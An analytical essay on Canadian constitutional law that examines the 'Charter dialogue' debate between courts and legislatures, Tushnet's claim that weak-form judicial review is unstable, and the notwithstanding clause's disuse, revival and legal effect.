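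## Do courts and legislatures hold a dialogue about rights?

In the Nordic countries, much of the debate about rights takes place before a bill becomes law. In Canada, much of it comes after a court strikes down a law, when the legislature must decide whether to pass another. Peter Hogg, a leading scholar of the Canadian constitution, and his student Allison Bushell called this exchange a dialogue, and Canadian judges and scholars have argued about the word ever since.

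Hogg and Bushell (1997), in *The Charter Dialogue between Courts and Legislatures*, tried to answer Bickel's objection to unelected judges by looking at what legislatures did after losing in court, rather than by adding another theory of how judges should decide. Usually the legislature passed a new law that achieved most of the old law's purpose by other means, with more protection for the right. They argued that if elected politicians can reverse, modify or avoid a ruling through ordinary legislation, the final decision is democratic.

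### Why a ruling leaves room for a new law

Legislatures can reply to a court by using the notwithstanding clause, but Hogg and Bushell thought section 1 of the Charter mattered more in practice. They observed that when a government defends a law as a reasonable limit under section 1, the dispute is nearly always about whether the law restricts the right more than necessary. If the government loses on that point, the judges have accepted the law's aim and objected only to its means. They have to explain what narrower law they would have upheld, and the legislature can then enact it.

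In 1990, for example, the Supreme Court struck down Ontario's ban on advertising by dentists but made clear it would accept narrower rules to maintain professional standards. Ontario's new rules allowed factual advertisements and banned those that were misleading or appealed to the public's fears.

The wording of some other rights also leaves room for a legislature to reply. Section 8 forbids only "unreasonable" searches, so a legislature can replace a search power that a court has struck down with a more reasonable one. Parliament rewrote the search powers in the Income Tax Act in 1986, after courts objected that a minister could issue the warrants, and again in 1994, after the Supreme Court objected that judges had no discretion to refuse one. Under the equality guarantee, a legislature that has wrongly excluded a group from a benefit can extend the benefit to that group or reduce it for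 everyone.

Hogg and Bushell accepted that judges sometimes do have the last word. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the purpose of the federal Lord's Day Act was to make people observe the Christian Sabbath, and no redrafting could make a law with that purpose constitutional. Politics can also prevent a reply. When the Court struck down the criminal law on abortion in 1988, it suggested that a less restrictive law might survive. A bill to enact one failed on a tied vote in the Senate, and Parliament has not passed one since.

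### The Supreme Court adopts the idea

In 1991, a Christian college in Edmonton dismissed Delwin Vriend, a laboratory coordinator, because he was gay. He could not complain under Alberta's human rights statute because it did not cover sexual orientation. In *Vriend v Alberta* (1998), the Supreme Court held that this omission breached the Charter's equality guarantee. Justice Frank Iacobucci drew on Hogg and Bushell to defend the Court's role, describing a "more dynamic interaction among the branches of governance". He reasoned that judges review legislatures' work and legislatures can respond with new laws or the notwithstanding clause, so each makes the other more accountable.

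*Vriend* was an awkward case in which to make this argument. The judges used a remedy called reading in, treating the statute as if it already included sexual orientation, rather than striking it down and waiting for a reply. Its protection therefore covered sexual orientation whether or not Alberta did anything. The provincial government considered using the notwithstanding clause but decided against it, and the legislature did not add sexual orientation to the statute until 2009.

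In *Six Degrees of Dialogue*, Manfredi and Kelly (1999) criticise Hogg and Bushell for studying only laws that courts had struck down, which leaves out cases like Vriend's. By their count, courts struck down a law in 63 percent of successful Charter claims between 1984 and 1992, but in only 25 percent between 1993 and 1997. Part of the fall reflects a shift towards challenging officials' conduct, where there may be no statute to replace.

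### Counting the replies

Ten years later, Hogg, Allison Thornton (formerly Bushell) and Wade Wright updated the count in *Charter Dialogue Revisited* (2007) and concluded that dialogue was "alive and well". In 2013, the political scientist Emmett Macfarlane published a much less encouraging count.

| Study | Sample | What counts as dialogue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogg and Bushell (1997) | 65 rulings striking down a law, by the Supreme Court and some lower courts | Any action by the legislature, including repeal | 80 percent (52) |
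| Manfredi and Kelly (1999) | The 41 Supreme Court rulings in that sample, grouped into 36 | The legislature amends the offending section after the Supreme Court rules | 33 percent (12) |
| Hogg and colleagues (2007) | 23 later rulings | A new law that achieves the old law's main aim | Described as the usual result |
| Macfarlane (2013) | 69 Supreme Court cases up to 2009 | A reply that adds something of the legislature's own or partly disagrees with the Court | 17 percent (12) |

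Hogg and Bushell's 80 percent figure includes some legislative responses that few people would call a reply. In seven cases the legislature simply repealed the provision, and in eleven it had changed the law before the final ruling. Their count of 44 amended laws, two-thirds of the sample, includes the same eleven, so legislatures amended only 33 laws, about half the sample, after the final ruling. Hogg and Bushell defended counting simple compliance by arguing that a dialogue can end in agreement.

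Manfredi and Kelly thought this was much too generous. They objected that Hogg and Bushell had taken most of their lower-court cases from Hogg's textbook, and had counted a single new drugs act as a reply to six rulings. More fundamentally, they argued that a legislature takes part in a dialogue as an equal only if it reflects on the ruling and revises its law to pursue its own aims. Repealing a section or replacing a whole act looked to them more like "Charter ventriloquism", with judges speaking through the legislature.

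This stricter rule explains nearly all of the gap between the two studies. Legislatures acted in 28 of Manfredi and Kelly's 36 cases (78 percent), so Hogg and Bushell's rule would have given almost the same result on the smaller sample.

The 1995 tobacco case, *RJR-MacDonald v Canada*, shows how much the classification of a legislative response depends on the rule used. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on tobacco advertising, but said it would have accepted a ban on "lifestyle" advertising, which associates smoking with things like glamour and excitement, or on advertising aimed at children. Within two years, Parliament passed a new Tobacco Act that banned lifestyle advertising and allowed companies to give adult smokers information about their brands. Hogg and Bushell treat this as a model of dialogue. Manfredi and Kelly code it as a negative response because Parliament replaced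 the whole act instead of amending a section.

But the form of a statute is weak evidence of whether the legislature had a choice. In 1984, the Supreme Court struck down Quebec's restrictions on who could attend English-language schools, a case that Manfredi and Kelly classify as genuine dialogue. Quebec could not use the notwithstanding clause in that case, and the Court refused to consider a defense under section 1. The province complied and updated its statute nine years later. Parliament had much more freedom over tobacco, and the Supreme Court upheld its new law in 2007.

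Macfarlane's rule avoids this problem because it depends on the content of the reply. In *Conceptual Precision and Parliamentary Systems of Rights* (2012), Macfarlane had tried to clarify what scholars mean by "dialogue", which they often describe as a middle ground between judicial supremacy and parliamentary sovereignty. His 2013 study found that legislatures usually complied with the Court or ignored it, and he concluded that Canada in practice has judicial supremacy. The pattern seems to have continued. By a later count, legislatures complied with 28 of 30 Supreme Court rulings under the Charter between 2010 and 2023, all but those on sex work and assisted dying.

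Compliance is also a matter of degree. *Redefining Legislative Compliance*, by Hughey, Ponkshe and Lawlor, finds that legislatures comply only in part 44.7 percent of the time. Their method still requires contestable judgments. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a power to intercept calls without a warrant in emergencies, because nobody had to tell the people intercepted afterwards. Hughey and her colleagues code Parliament's response as partial compliance because they think it added no oversight. But the 2013 act does require the government to notify those people, the safeguard the Court had found missing.

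The studies largely agree that legislatures usually passed another law after a ruling, usually within two years, and seldom contradicted the judges. This is good evidence that a Charter ruling rarely ends a government's involvement in a subject, but it doesn't show that the legislature got what it wanted, because a legislature that gives in reluctantly will often pass the same law as one that agrees with the ruling. Manfredi and Kelly also raise the problem that legislators may choose a less effective policy from the start because it will be easier to defend in court. Tushnet calls this policy distortion, and counting legislative replies cannot detect it.

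Counts of legislative replies also can't settle whether Canadian courts are weaker than American ones. Petter (2007), in *Taking Dialogue Theory Much too Seriously*, argues that frequent replies don't prove that they are, and he and another critic, Grant Huscroft, suspect that American legislatures reply just as often. In *A Reply on "Charter Dialogue Revisited"* (2007), Hogg, Thornton and Wright call this speculation. But they also say that nobody has published a comparable American study, and they acknowledge that many states kept passing new death penalty laws as the United States Supreme Court tightened its restrictions.

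### When Parliament adopted the dissent

The strongest example of Parliament responding successfully to the Court began with the prosecution of Hubert O'Connor, a Catholic bishop, for sexual offences against former pupils of a residential school he had run. His lawyers wanted the women's medical, counselling and school records. In *R v O'Connor* (1995), five Supreme Court judges set out a procedure for records held by third parties such as therapists. The defence had to show that the records were likely to be relevant, and the trial judge would then read them and decide what to release. The other four judges wanted a stricter test that gave more weight to the complainants' privacy and equality.

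In 1997, Parliament passed a law that largely followed the four dissenters. It requires a trial judge to consider the complainant's privacy, society's interest in encouraging victims to report sexual offences, and the accused's right to a defense before looking at a record. Parliament did not use the notwithstanding clause. It acted on its own view of what the Charter required, an approach Roach calls coordinate construction in *Sharpening the Dialogue Debate*.

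The Supreme Court upheld the law in *R v Mills* (1999), with only Chief Justice Antonio Lamer dissenting in part. The majority reasoned that *O'Connor* had set rules where Parliament had made none, and that other rules could also satisfy the Charter. It added that courts have no monopoly on protecting rights.

Roach called such laws "in-your-face" replies in a 2001 book, and argued that a legislature that rejects the Court's reading should have to say so by using the notwithstanding clause. Otherwise, he feared, politicians would expand the rights of popular groups at the expense of unpopular ones, such as people accused of sexual assault. The political scientist Dennis Baker defends Parliament's choice as a "minority retort" to a divided court. A five-to-four split strengthens his argument, since Parliament is then siding with some judges against others. But Roach's argument is stronger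 when, as here, the people who stand to lose are unlikely to find defenders in any legislature.

It is also hard to tell how far Parliament persuaded the judges. Two judges from the *O'Connor* majority had left the Court by the time it decided *Mills*. But Iacobucci, who had been in that majority, wrote the *Mills* judgment jointly with Beverley McLachlin, who had dissented in *O'Connor*, so at least one judge accepted rules he had not originally chosen.

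*O'Connor* does not appear in either of the 1990s counts, because the Court had not struck down a law, though a similar exchange does. In *R v Daviault* (1994), the Court held that extreme drunkenness could be a defense to sexual assault. After a public outcry, Parliament abolished the defense for violent offences the next year, adding a long preamble about violence against women and children. Manfredi and Kelly call this an excellent example of genuine dialogue, and Hogg and Bushell wondered how the judges would react. In *R v Brown* (2022), 27 years after Parliament passed the law, the Supreme Court unanimously struck it down, and within weeks Parliament passed a narrower one along lines the judges had suggested.

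### Prisoner voting

Parliament had less success with prisoner voting. In 1993 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred every inmate from voting, and that year Parliament narrowed the ban to inmates serving two years or more. Richard Sauvé, who had brought the first case, challenged the new ban too. A trial judge struck it down in 1995, and the Federal Court of Appeal restored it in 1999.

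The case therefore returned to the Supreme Court as what Canadian scholars call a second look, in which judges review a legislature's reply to an earlier ruling. The government argued that the judges should defer to Parliament because it had considered the question again. In *Sauvé v Canada* (2002), the Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. McLachlin, by then chief justice, wrote that dialogue should not become a rule of "if at first you don't succeed, try, try again". The dissenters thought Parliament had made a reasonable choice on a question of political philosophy and the Court should respect it.

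Manfredi, an expert witness for the government in the case, later titled an article about it "The Day the Dialogue Died". Hogg and colleagues replied that *Sauvé* is an exception that follows from the Charter's text. The right to vote has no built-in qualification and the notwithstanding clause does not cover it, so Parliament could succeed only by justifying the ban under section 1, and the majority found no sufficiently important purpose for it. The text explains why Parliament could not override the ruling, but not why its second attempt failed, since four judges reading the same text would have upheld the ban. The attempt failed because the other five disagreed with Parliament about the reasons for punishing people in this way.

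Dixon, in *The Supreme Court of Canada, Charter Dialogue, and Deference*, proposes a rule for cases where a legislature has responded to an earlier ruling. Judges could be bold in the first case, because they can get past blockages in the legislative process that leave rights unprotected. But they should accept a reasonable reply, because the legislature has now dealt with the problem. This rule fits *Mills* well and would probably have changed the result in *Sauvé*. It is weak where the people affected cannot vote, because a legislature may consider their claims twice and have no more reason to listen the second time.

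### Is "dialogue" the right word?

Waldron objects that the Charter lets judges say what a right means, while a legislature that uses the notwithstanding clause must present itself as setting the right aside, even if it sincerely believes the judges have misread it. Manfredi and Kelly make a related complaint about legislative replies under section 1. Hogg and Bushell write of legislatures respecting Charter values "identified by the Court", which assumes that the judges identified them correctly. On this view, a legislature can choose how to comply but cannot dispute the ruling. Manfredi and Kelly point out that even appealing a ruling, which means openly arguing to a higher court that it is wrong, doesn't count as part of the dialogue.

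Kavanagh wants scholars to drop the dialogue metaphor for different reasons. She thinks it makes accepting a ruling look like surrender and defying one look like proper engagement. She finds legislatures in Canada and Britain "consistently compliant rather than conversational", and attributes this to comity. Her criticism applies most clearly to Macfarlane's count, in which a legislature's sincere agreement with the judges counts as a failure of dialogue. Hogg and Bushell avoid this criticism by counting agreement as dialogue, but then almost anything a legislature does after losing a case qualifies.

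Defenders reply that critics expect too much of the word "dialogue". Hogg and his colleagues said in 2007 that it describes what happens after a ruling and was never meant to justify judicial review or guide judges. Haigh and Sobkin, in *Does the Observer Have an Effect?*, analyzed every use of the metaphor by Canadian courts and found that judges had mostly used it descriptively. But Hogg and Bushell's original article had used its count of legislative replies to conclude that the attack on the Charter as undemocratic "cannot be sustained". The 2007 position is easier to defend, but it leaves Bickel's objection largely unanswered.

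Hogg, Thornton and Wright still maintained that Canada has weaker judicial review than the United States, mainly because of section 33. Their critics thought the clause hardly mattered, since only Quebec had used it to defeat a Supreme Court ruling. The three replied that public opinion or a change of governing party could end politicians' reluctance to use it. The clause's revival since 2018 has shown that this reluctance was not permanent.

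## Does weak-form review stay weak?

For three decades, legislatures outside Quebec hardly used Canada's notwithstanding clause, and then several of them began using it. Both periods are relevant to Tushnet's *New Forms of Judicial Review and the Persistence of Rights* (2003), which suggested that weak-form review may be unstable. It may revert to parliamentary supremacy if the legislature routinely ignores or overrides the courts, or become strong-form review in practice, though not in law, if the legislature never responds to them. Many positions between the two are possible in theory, but Tushnet suspected that real institutions would cluster near the extremes.

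He didn't call either outcome inevitable, and he thought it was too early to judge. In a 2008 book he still described the instability as possible, and he recommended weak-form review as a way to enforce social welfare rights, such as rights to housing and health care.

### How the middle might give way

The simplest way for a government to preserve parliamentary supremacy is to stand by its law. Tushnet asks why a minister who has made a statement of compatibility should give way when a British court later declares the law incompatible, since the government has already considered the question and reached the opposite view.

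A government can also comply only on paper. In *Government of South Africa v Grootboom* (2000), the authorities had evicted people who left appalling living conditions and moved onto land reserved for low-cost housing. South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the state's housing policy was unconstitutional because it did nothing for people in desperate need. The court told the government to revise the policy, but did not order it to house the people who had sued. Tushnet counts this as weak-form review because the court states a general requirement and can adjust it after seeing what the government does. But a government could satisfy the ruling by writing a plan it never carries out.

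Sometimes the judges retreat. In *Mills*, Canada's Supreme Court upheld a law modeled on the dissent in *O'Connor*. This looks like a successful dialogue, but Tushnet thinks the judges gave in to political opposition and saved face by describing *O'Connor* as an ordinary common-law rule. Courts in strong-form systems may occasionally need to retreat this way to protect their authority, but it is odd in Canada, where Parliament could have rejected the ruling openly by using the notwithstanding clause.

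Weak-form review starts to drift toward strong-form review because replying to a ruling is politically difficult. A Canadian government that wants to override a ruling must keep its own members together, which leaves it with less support and less time for its other bills. It may disagree with the judges and still decide that a reply isn't worth the effort. The Canadian abortion bill failed after the government, wary of imposing party discipline, let its members vote as they wished. A ruling can therefore become final even though few people in government have changed their minds.

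Even a successful legislative reply has a drawback. Suppose a court holds that the police need more evidence before they search for signs of terrorism, and the legislature rewrites the law to match. Investigators may still get every warrant they ask for, but they spend time getting them that they would otherwise have spent on other cases.

Tushnet expected the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg to strengthen British declarations of incompatibility. The court gives each state some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, to apply the Convention in light of its own circumstances. Tushnet thought that once a British court had declared a law incompatible, ministers would struggle to argue that British circumstances justified it. The Strasbourg judges would have to choose which British institution to defer to, and he expected them to trust other judges. A declaration would therefore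 make a Strasbourg ruling against Britain more likely.

He also thinks that courts which supervise government plans can end up running them. In 1955 the US Supreme Court told school boards to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". Many of the resulting plans changed little, and by 1968 the Court was demanding plans that would work immediately. Lower courts eventually specified in great detail how schools should operate. The analogy is imperfect because American courts had strong-form review all along, but a South African court that grew tired of inadequate housing plans could follow the same path.

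### What would count against Tushnet?

The thesis that weak-form review is unstable is hard to test because drift in either direction would fit it, and Tushnet says that one country might move toward parliamentary supremacy on some questions and judicial supremacy on others. Rare use of an override proves little, since the legislature may agree with the court.

But he does describe the middle, where legislatures would respond only occasionally to rulings they disagree with. A country that did this for decades, accepting some rulings and rejecting others on the same kinds of question, would be good evidence against him.

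Gardbaum is more optimistic. He compares the new Commonwealth model to a mixed economy, which suggests an answer to Tushnet, since governments have moved mixed economies toward the state or the market many times without ending up with a pure version of either. Kavanagh lists Gardbaum among the scholars who would amend section 33 so that legislatures could use it to express reasonable disagreement with judges. If better wording would revive the clause, its long disuse reflects a fault in that provision rather than in weak-form review.

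### Why Canadian legislatures stopped using the clause

Between 1989 and 2017, Alberta's legislature was the only one outside Quebec to pass a law using Canada's notwithstanding clause, which it did in 2000 to protect its definition of marriage. Kavanagh reviews four common explanations for this reluctance.

One explanation is that Quebec discredited the notwithstanding clause at the start by applying it to every statute in the province. Manfredi, whom Kavanagh quotes, observed that Canadians saw a use of the clause they found outrageous before they saw an equally unpopular Supreme Court ruling. Quebec's 1988 override for French-only signs probably did more damage, because it set off protests and cabinet resignations. It also helped defeat the Meech Lake Accord, a package of constitutional amendments meant to win Quebec's agreement to the constitution of 1982. The accord would have made the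 federal government choose Supreme Court judges from lists submitted by the provinces, so its failure denied the provinces another check on the Court.

Another explanation is that politicians feared voters would see an override as an attack on the Charter. This fear had some basis. After a public outcry in 1998, Alberta withdrew a bill that used the clause to limit compensation for people the province had sterilized against their will.

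Other scholars blame the text. Waldron complains that it makes a legislature present itself as setting a right aside. Tushnet would prefer wording that let a legislature say that it reads the Charter differently and wants to protect its law from a judicial mistake. He concedes that such wording would be hard to draft for pre-emptive use, when there is no ruling to disagree with. The five-year limit also deters governments, because one that accepts the political damage once gets only a short reprieve.

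Finally, legislatures have milder options, namely a defense under section 1 or a narrower law after losing.

The wording, the time limit and the milder options have been in place throughout the Charter's history. They may have kept use of the clause low, but they can't explain why use fell after 1988 or rose after 2018. Quebec's early conduct explains the fall much better, and a change in how politically damaging it was to use the clause could explain both the fall and the rise.

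### Respect as an explanation

Kavanagh accepts that political costs mattered but thinks they are the smaller part of the explanation. In her view, governments and legislatures generally presume that they should comply with a ruling, even one they think mistaken, unless the circumstances are exceptional. She compares this to how courts treat precedent, which they normally follow but can overrule for strong reasons. If legislatures set aside every ruling they disliked, judges could not hold governments to account, and people who won their cases could not rely on the judgment.

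On this account, the drafters deliberately made overriding difficult, and its rare use means that the system is working. Kavanagh compares the override to a boiler's safety valve, which nobody would think was broken just because it had not released in twenty years of operation.

Kavanagh's best evidence is British, since ministers there have often complied with rulings when defying them could have won votes. But those ministers also had to consider the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. New Zealand's governments are not subject to that court, and they have complied much less readily. There are too few New Zealand cases to settle the matter, but they suggest that Strasbourg explains much of the compliance Kavanagh attributes to mutual respect.

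Even if Kavanagh is right about motives, this doesn't fully answer Tushnet. Whether a legislature complies out of respect or fear, the judges' view stays in place, so a citizen who disagrees with the ruling is in much the same position. Kavanagh would answer that the legislature can still act in an exceptional case, which the US Congress cannot do by ordinary statute. It then matters who decides which cases are exceptional.

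### Did anyone agree that the clause should be rare?

Kavanagh relies partly on statements from 1981 that the clause was a safety valve, and says that even its supporters never argued for routine use. Archival research published in 2026 disputes that the negotiators shared any such understanding. According to that research, scholars who believe in a norm of rare use mostly quote people who disliked the clause, such as Trudeau and Chrétien. Ontario's premier, Bill Davis, who accepted it to break the deadlock, described it as "something you would rather not have".

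The premiers who insisted on the clause took a broader view. Lougheed had suggested the idea by February 1979, more than two years before the final bargain. In 1983 Grant Notley, an opposition leader in Alberta's legislature, asked him whether the clause was only for miscarriages of justice. Lougheed replied that it went "far beyond" that and would apply when courts were deciding major matters of public policy. By 1999 he and Blakeney were both saying publicly that governments should be more willing to use it. The archival study found no statement by Lougheed, Blakeney or Lyon that called the clause exceptional or a last resort.

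The drafting history is also evidence against a rule that overrides should be rare. Some negotiators wanted an override to need the support of at least 60 percent of a legislature, but the final text requires only an ordinary majority.

Kavanagh's account and the archival study conflict less than they appear to. A negotiator could want the clause for major matters of public policy without wanting it used every week, so Kavanagh can be right that nobody proposed routine use. But Lougheed's standard covers far more than the absurd rulings Chrétien had in mind. The negotiators seem to have agreed on a text while hoping for different things from it.

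A norm could still have developed later through practice, and the clause's long disuse outside Quebec is some evidence that one did, but if so, it was fragile. Doug Ford in Ontario, François Legault in Quebec and Scott Moe in Saskatchewan all won re-election after their governments had used the clause, and it was not a major concern for voters in any of those elections. The clause's procedural requirements have not forced much debate either. Legislatures passed about half of the bills that have used it since 2018 with little deliberation, typically in under a month. Kavanagh herself says that political restraint looks shaky and that critics should make overrides an election issue.

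### Provincial rights and the revival

The restraint may have weakened when it did because overriding came to have fewer downsides for the provinces at about the time that losing in court became more likely. Researchers who coded all 301 cases from 1984 to 2020 in which the Supreme Court reviewed a federal or provincial statute under the Charter make this argument.

They start from the federal government's power to appoint the judges of the Supreme Court and of every province's superior courts. When these judges strike down a provincial law, they apply a national standard to a matter that the constitution leaves to the provinces, whereas striking down a federal law doesn't impose a provincial standard. The clause was partly a defense against this centralizing effect, and the federal government needs it less because it can influence the courts through appointments.

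Party politics made overrides less politically risky for premiers. The Liberals won federal office in 2015, and by 2019 conservative parties governed seven of the ten provinces and were already fighting the federal government over carbon taxes and energy regulation. Justin Trudeau's criticism of overrides then made it easier for premiers to present the notwithstanding clause as a defense against Ottawa, without attacking judges directly.

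The other half of the explanation is that the Court struck down or rewrote provincial laws in a growing share of the cases it heard: 6 of 29 (21 percent) in the 1990s, 10 of 24 (42 percent) in the next decade, and 8 of 13 (62 percent) between 2011 and 2020.

These figures are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Provincial defeats fell from ten to eight, and their share rose because the Court heard fewer cases. If two of the last thirteen had gone the other way, the share would have been 46 percent, close to that of the decade before. The 1990s are also a flattering baseline, since the study's overall total implies that provinces lost about a third of their cases before 1991. The researchers acknowledge that the Court may have declined to hear challenges to laws it would have upheld.

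The timing also fits poorly with a theory based on Supreme Court rulings, because no province has used the clause in response to one since 1988. The researchers suggest that provinces now override lower-court rulings, or act before any ruling, because they expect to lose on appeal. That is plausible, but Saskatchewan won the appeal over Catholic school funding after overriding the trial judge. The Court also struck down federal laws more often after 2010, in 51 percent of cases, up from around 30 percent, but Parliament still hasn't used the clause.

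The partisan half of the explanation seems stronger, since right-of-center governments are responsible for every override since 2018. If conservative premiers kept using the override under a Conservative prime minister, conflict with Ottawa would seem less important than the study suggests.

### Can one country drift both ways?

Canada appears to have moved toward both parliamentary supremacy and strong-form review. Quebec's blanket declarations under the notwithstanding clause brought that province close to parliamentary supremacy for most of the 1980s. Elsewhere, review after 1988 looked much more like the strong form, and in 2003 Tushnet judged Canada "much closer to a strong-form system" than the clause's keenest defenders believed. That was a fair description at the time but no longer fits several provinces.

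The two patterns also exist side by side. For federal laws, including all of the criminal law, courts in practice still have the last word on the rights that the clause covers. Pierre Poilievre, the federal Conservative leader, promised to change this in the 2025 election campaign but lost. Provincial legislatures, however, have decided questions about religious symbols and school strikes without waiting for a court to rule on their laws. Neither pattern matches the occasional, considered disagreement with a ruling that defenders of the weak form had in mind. Saskatchewan's 2018 law on Catholic schools and Ontario's 2021 law on election advertising came closer, since each responded to a court ruling, though only from a lower court.

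On individual questions, the record mostly supports Tushnet, but it gives less support to the idea that a country settles permanently at one end. Governments revived the notwithstanding clause, its text unchanged, after some scholars had concluded that it was dead through lack of use. An unused power remains available when the politics change, so a long period of compliance is weak evidence about the next decade. This fits Gardbaum's mixed economy reasonably well.

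Britain's near-complete compliance might not last either. The Rwanda Act showed that a government could reject a Supreme Court ruling within weeks, and two opposition parties now promise to repeal the Human Rights Act, which Parliament could do by a simple majority. Repeal would be a bigger change than any number of overrides, and it has become a serious proposal even though governments have rarely defied a declaration.

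Judicial declarations that a law breaches rights despite a valid override could now change the strength of review in Canada. Four Supreme Court judges accepted such declarations in principle in the Bill 21 case. Kavanagh had warned against them a year earlier. She pointed out that British politicians treat declarations as authoritative rulings, not as advice. If Canadian politicians did the same, courts would recover much of the power that an override takes away. She feared that if premiers ignored the declarations, the courts would lose a political fight and some of their authority.

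## Does an override change the ruling, the right or the founding text?

Canada's judges disagree about whether a court may declare that a law protected by an override breaches the Charter. The answer depends on what an override does. Legislators who want to keep a law that a court has ruled against could replace the court's reading of the text with their own, accept that the right applies and depart from it anyway, leave the right in place and remove only the court's usual remedy, or amend the text. The challenger loses under all four, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different effects on later cases and on the charter itself.

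### One clause, four acts

Suppose a charter contains the clause "No one shall be punished for peaceful speech". The legislature passes a law fining anyone who protests within 100 metres of a hospital, and the police fine a woman who stood quietly outside one with a placard about nurses' pay. A court rules that the law breaches the clause, because holding up a placard is peaceful speech and a fine is a punishment.

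Legislators might think the court misread the clause. They could pass an act declaring that a rule about where people may protest doesn't punish speech, because the woman could have held the same placard elsewhere. If courts must accept this reading, the fine is lawful and nobody has breached the charter.

Legislators might instead agree with the court about the clause but think it more important that patients can reach a hospital without passing through a protest. They would then declare that the law operates in spite of the clause, so the right still exists but doesn't govern this law. This is a derogation, like the one Britain made to detain foreign terrorism suspects. Finland's exceptive acts work in a similar way.

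A legislature could also leave the right in force against the hospital law and remove only the court's power to strike the law down. The woman would still have to pay, but a judge could declare that the fine violated her rights, as a British judge can. The state would be in breach for as long as the law lasted, whereas after a departure there is no breach to declare, because the clause doesn't apply to the law. The charter's drafters would have to decide which remedies a legislature can suspend, since a court that can't strike down the law might still be able to award compensation.

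Finally, the legislature could start the process of amending the clause to read "No one shall be punished for peaceful speech, except near a hospital".

The table compares the four acts. The last column concerns a man whom the police later fine for the same kind of protest outside a courthouse, under a similar law that no override or exception covers.

| Act | Words of the clause | Accepted meaning | Effect on the hospital law | The later courthouse case |
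|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the court's reading | Unchanged | The legislature's narrower reading | The clause permits the law | The man probably loses, because the new reading covers his case too |
| Departing from the right | Unchanged | The court's reading | The clause doesn't govern the law while the departure lasts | The man wins |
| Suspending the remedy | Unchanged | The court's reading | The law breaches the clause but stays in force | The man wins |
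| Amending the text | Changed | Follows the new words | The clause permits the law unless someone amends it again | The man probably wins, because the exception covers only hospitals |

Of the three acts that leave the founding text unchanged, replacing the court's interpretation has the widest effect. Legislators could limit their interpretation to the hospital law, but then it would hardly be an interpretation, since the same words would mean one thing outside a hospital and another outside a courthouse. Amending the text may affect other cases less, though it looks more drastic, because a judge could infer from an exception for hospitals that the drafters did not want any others.

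### Misgivings and disagreements

Canada's section 33 clearly doesn't amend the Charter, but scholars dispute which of the other three acts it allows.

The word "notwithstanding" marks which of two rules prevails. Adams and Bower's *Notwithstanding History* traces it to the Latin *non obstante*, a phrase English kings used to exempt people from statutes, probably following the example of the popes. The English Bill of Rights of 1688 took this power from the Crown, but Parliament could still make exceptions by statute. Canadian law often uses the word. For example, the Canada Evidence Act lets some adults with mental disabilities testify on a promise to tell the truth, notwithstanding any act that requires an oath. Parliament was making an exception to the oath requirement, not correcting judges' interpretation of it.

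On this ordinary meaning, a legislature that uses section 33 is making an exception to a right, which is why Waldron objects to the clause. He distinguishes rights misgivings from rights disagreements. Legislators have misgivings if they doubt that a right is as important as the charter makes it. They have a disagreement if they care about the right but think the court is wrong about what it requires. Most legislators who voted for the hospital law probably believe in free speech and think it doesn't include a right to protest beside a hospital. Yet under section 33, they could protect the law only by declaring that it operates in spite of free speech, as if they had misgivings.

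People tend to understand the notwithstanding clause as overriding rights themselves. The Library of Parliament's *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* describes it as a power "to override certain rights and freedoms". Macfarlane goes further and treats Quebec's immediate use of the clause for Bill 21 as an implicit acknowledgement that the law was unconstitutional. But this doesn't follow, because a member of the National Assembly could have believed that the law respected religious freedom and still expected judges to disagree. She could have said so in debate, and the Assembly could have said so in a preamble. The wording of section 33 doesn't prevent legislators from giving this explanation, but it does make the explanation harder to believe.

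Jeffrey Goldsworthy, an Australian constitutional scholar, argued in 2003 that Canada's notwithstanding clause answers the democratic objection to judicial review even if legislatures seldom use it. If politicians hold back because voters would punish them, the voters have in effect made the choice. Waldron replied that the clause forces a legislature to misrepresent its position. If he is right, voters may punish politicians for seeming to hold rights in contempt when they don't. His reply was stronger when overrides were politically dangerous, but three premiers have now used the clause and won re-election.

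Dwight Newman, a Canadian constitutional scholar, defends the clause as a way for legislatures to take part in interpreting rights. He thinks they have abilities that courts lack, and that Canadians in different provinces may reasonably understand rights differently. The history gives him some support, since one of the common justifications Kavanagh lists for including the clause was to correct misguided judicial decisions. But another was to let legislatures give priority to rights or values outside the Charter, and a legislature that does this is departing from a Charter right rather than interpreting it. Section 33 also doesn't mention courts or rulings, which is odd if its main purpose was to let legislatures respond to them.

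Newman may be right about why some legislators use the clause, but using it doesn't change what the Charter means. The Supreme Court held in *Ford* that freedom of expression covers commercial signs. When Quebec overrode that freedom in 1988 to keep its French-only signs, the holding still applied to every statute without an override. Legally, the override was a departure from the right, even if every member who voted for it thought the judges were wrong.

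Waldron would presumably prefer a clause that let legislators state their own reading. Pal, in *Democracy and the Notwithstanding Clause*, criticises Waldron's democratic account for idealising legislatures and ignoring the risk of self-dealing. The hospital law illustrates that risk, because the woman with the placard was protesting about nurses' pay, which the government may well set. Legislators who decide that "peaceful speech" excludes her protest may be sincere, but their reading also protects them from criticism.

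### What does section 33 suspend?

Section 33 provides that a protected law has "such operation as it would have but for" the Charter provisions named in the declaration. In a 2021 article, the Canadian legal philosopher Grégoire Webber argued that this affects only whether the law operates. Normally a law that conflicts with the Charter has no force, and section 33 removes that consequence. In his view, the right remains, and courts can still examine the law. Robert Leckey and Eric Mendelsohn took a similar view in 2022 and emphasized what voters can learn from a court's findings. On both accounts, section 33 suspends the remedy, so the woman in the example would have to pay the fine but could get a declaration from a court.

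Geoffrey Sigalet, a political scientist, draws the opposite conclusion from the same words. He argues that because the law must operate as it would "but for" certain provisions, courts must treat it as though those provisions weren't there. The provisions still exist, but voters and politicians decide whether the law respects them. On his reading, a court can't say whether the legislature has departed from a right or merely understands it differently.

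Leckey (2024), in *Legislative Choices in Using Section 33 and Judicial Scrutiny*, replies that it is a stretch to say section 33 "prohibits" review, because the drafters could easily have used a privative clause, the standard way for legislatures to keep courts from reviewing a decision. Adams and Bower also find nothing in the text or its purposes that stops a court from considering whether a protected law infringes a right.

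Each side also relies on *Ford*. Leckey thinks the Supreme Court decided only what a legislature must do to use the clause. Maxime St-Hilaire and two co-authors think any honest reading of the case shows that rights don't apply to a protected law at all, so courts have nothing to declare. Leckey's reading seems better, because he finds no sign that the judges considered declarations.

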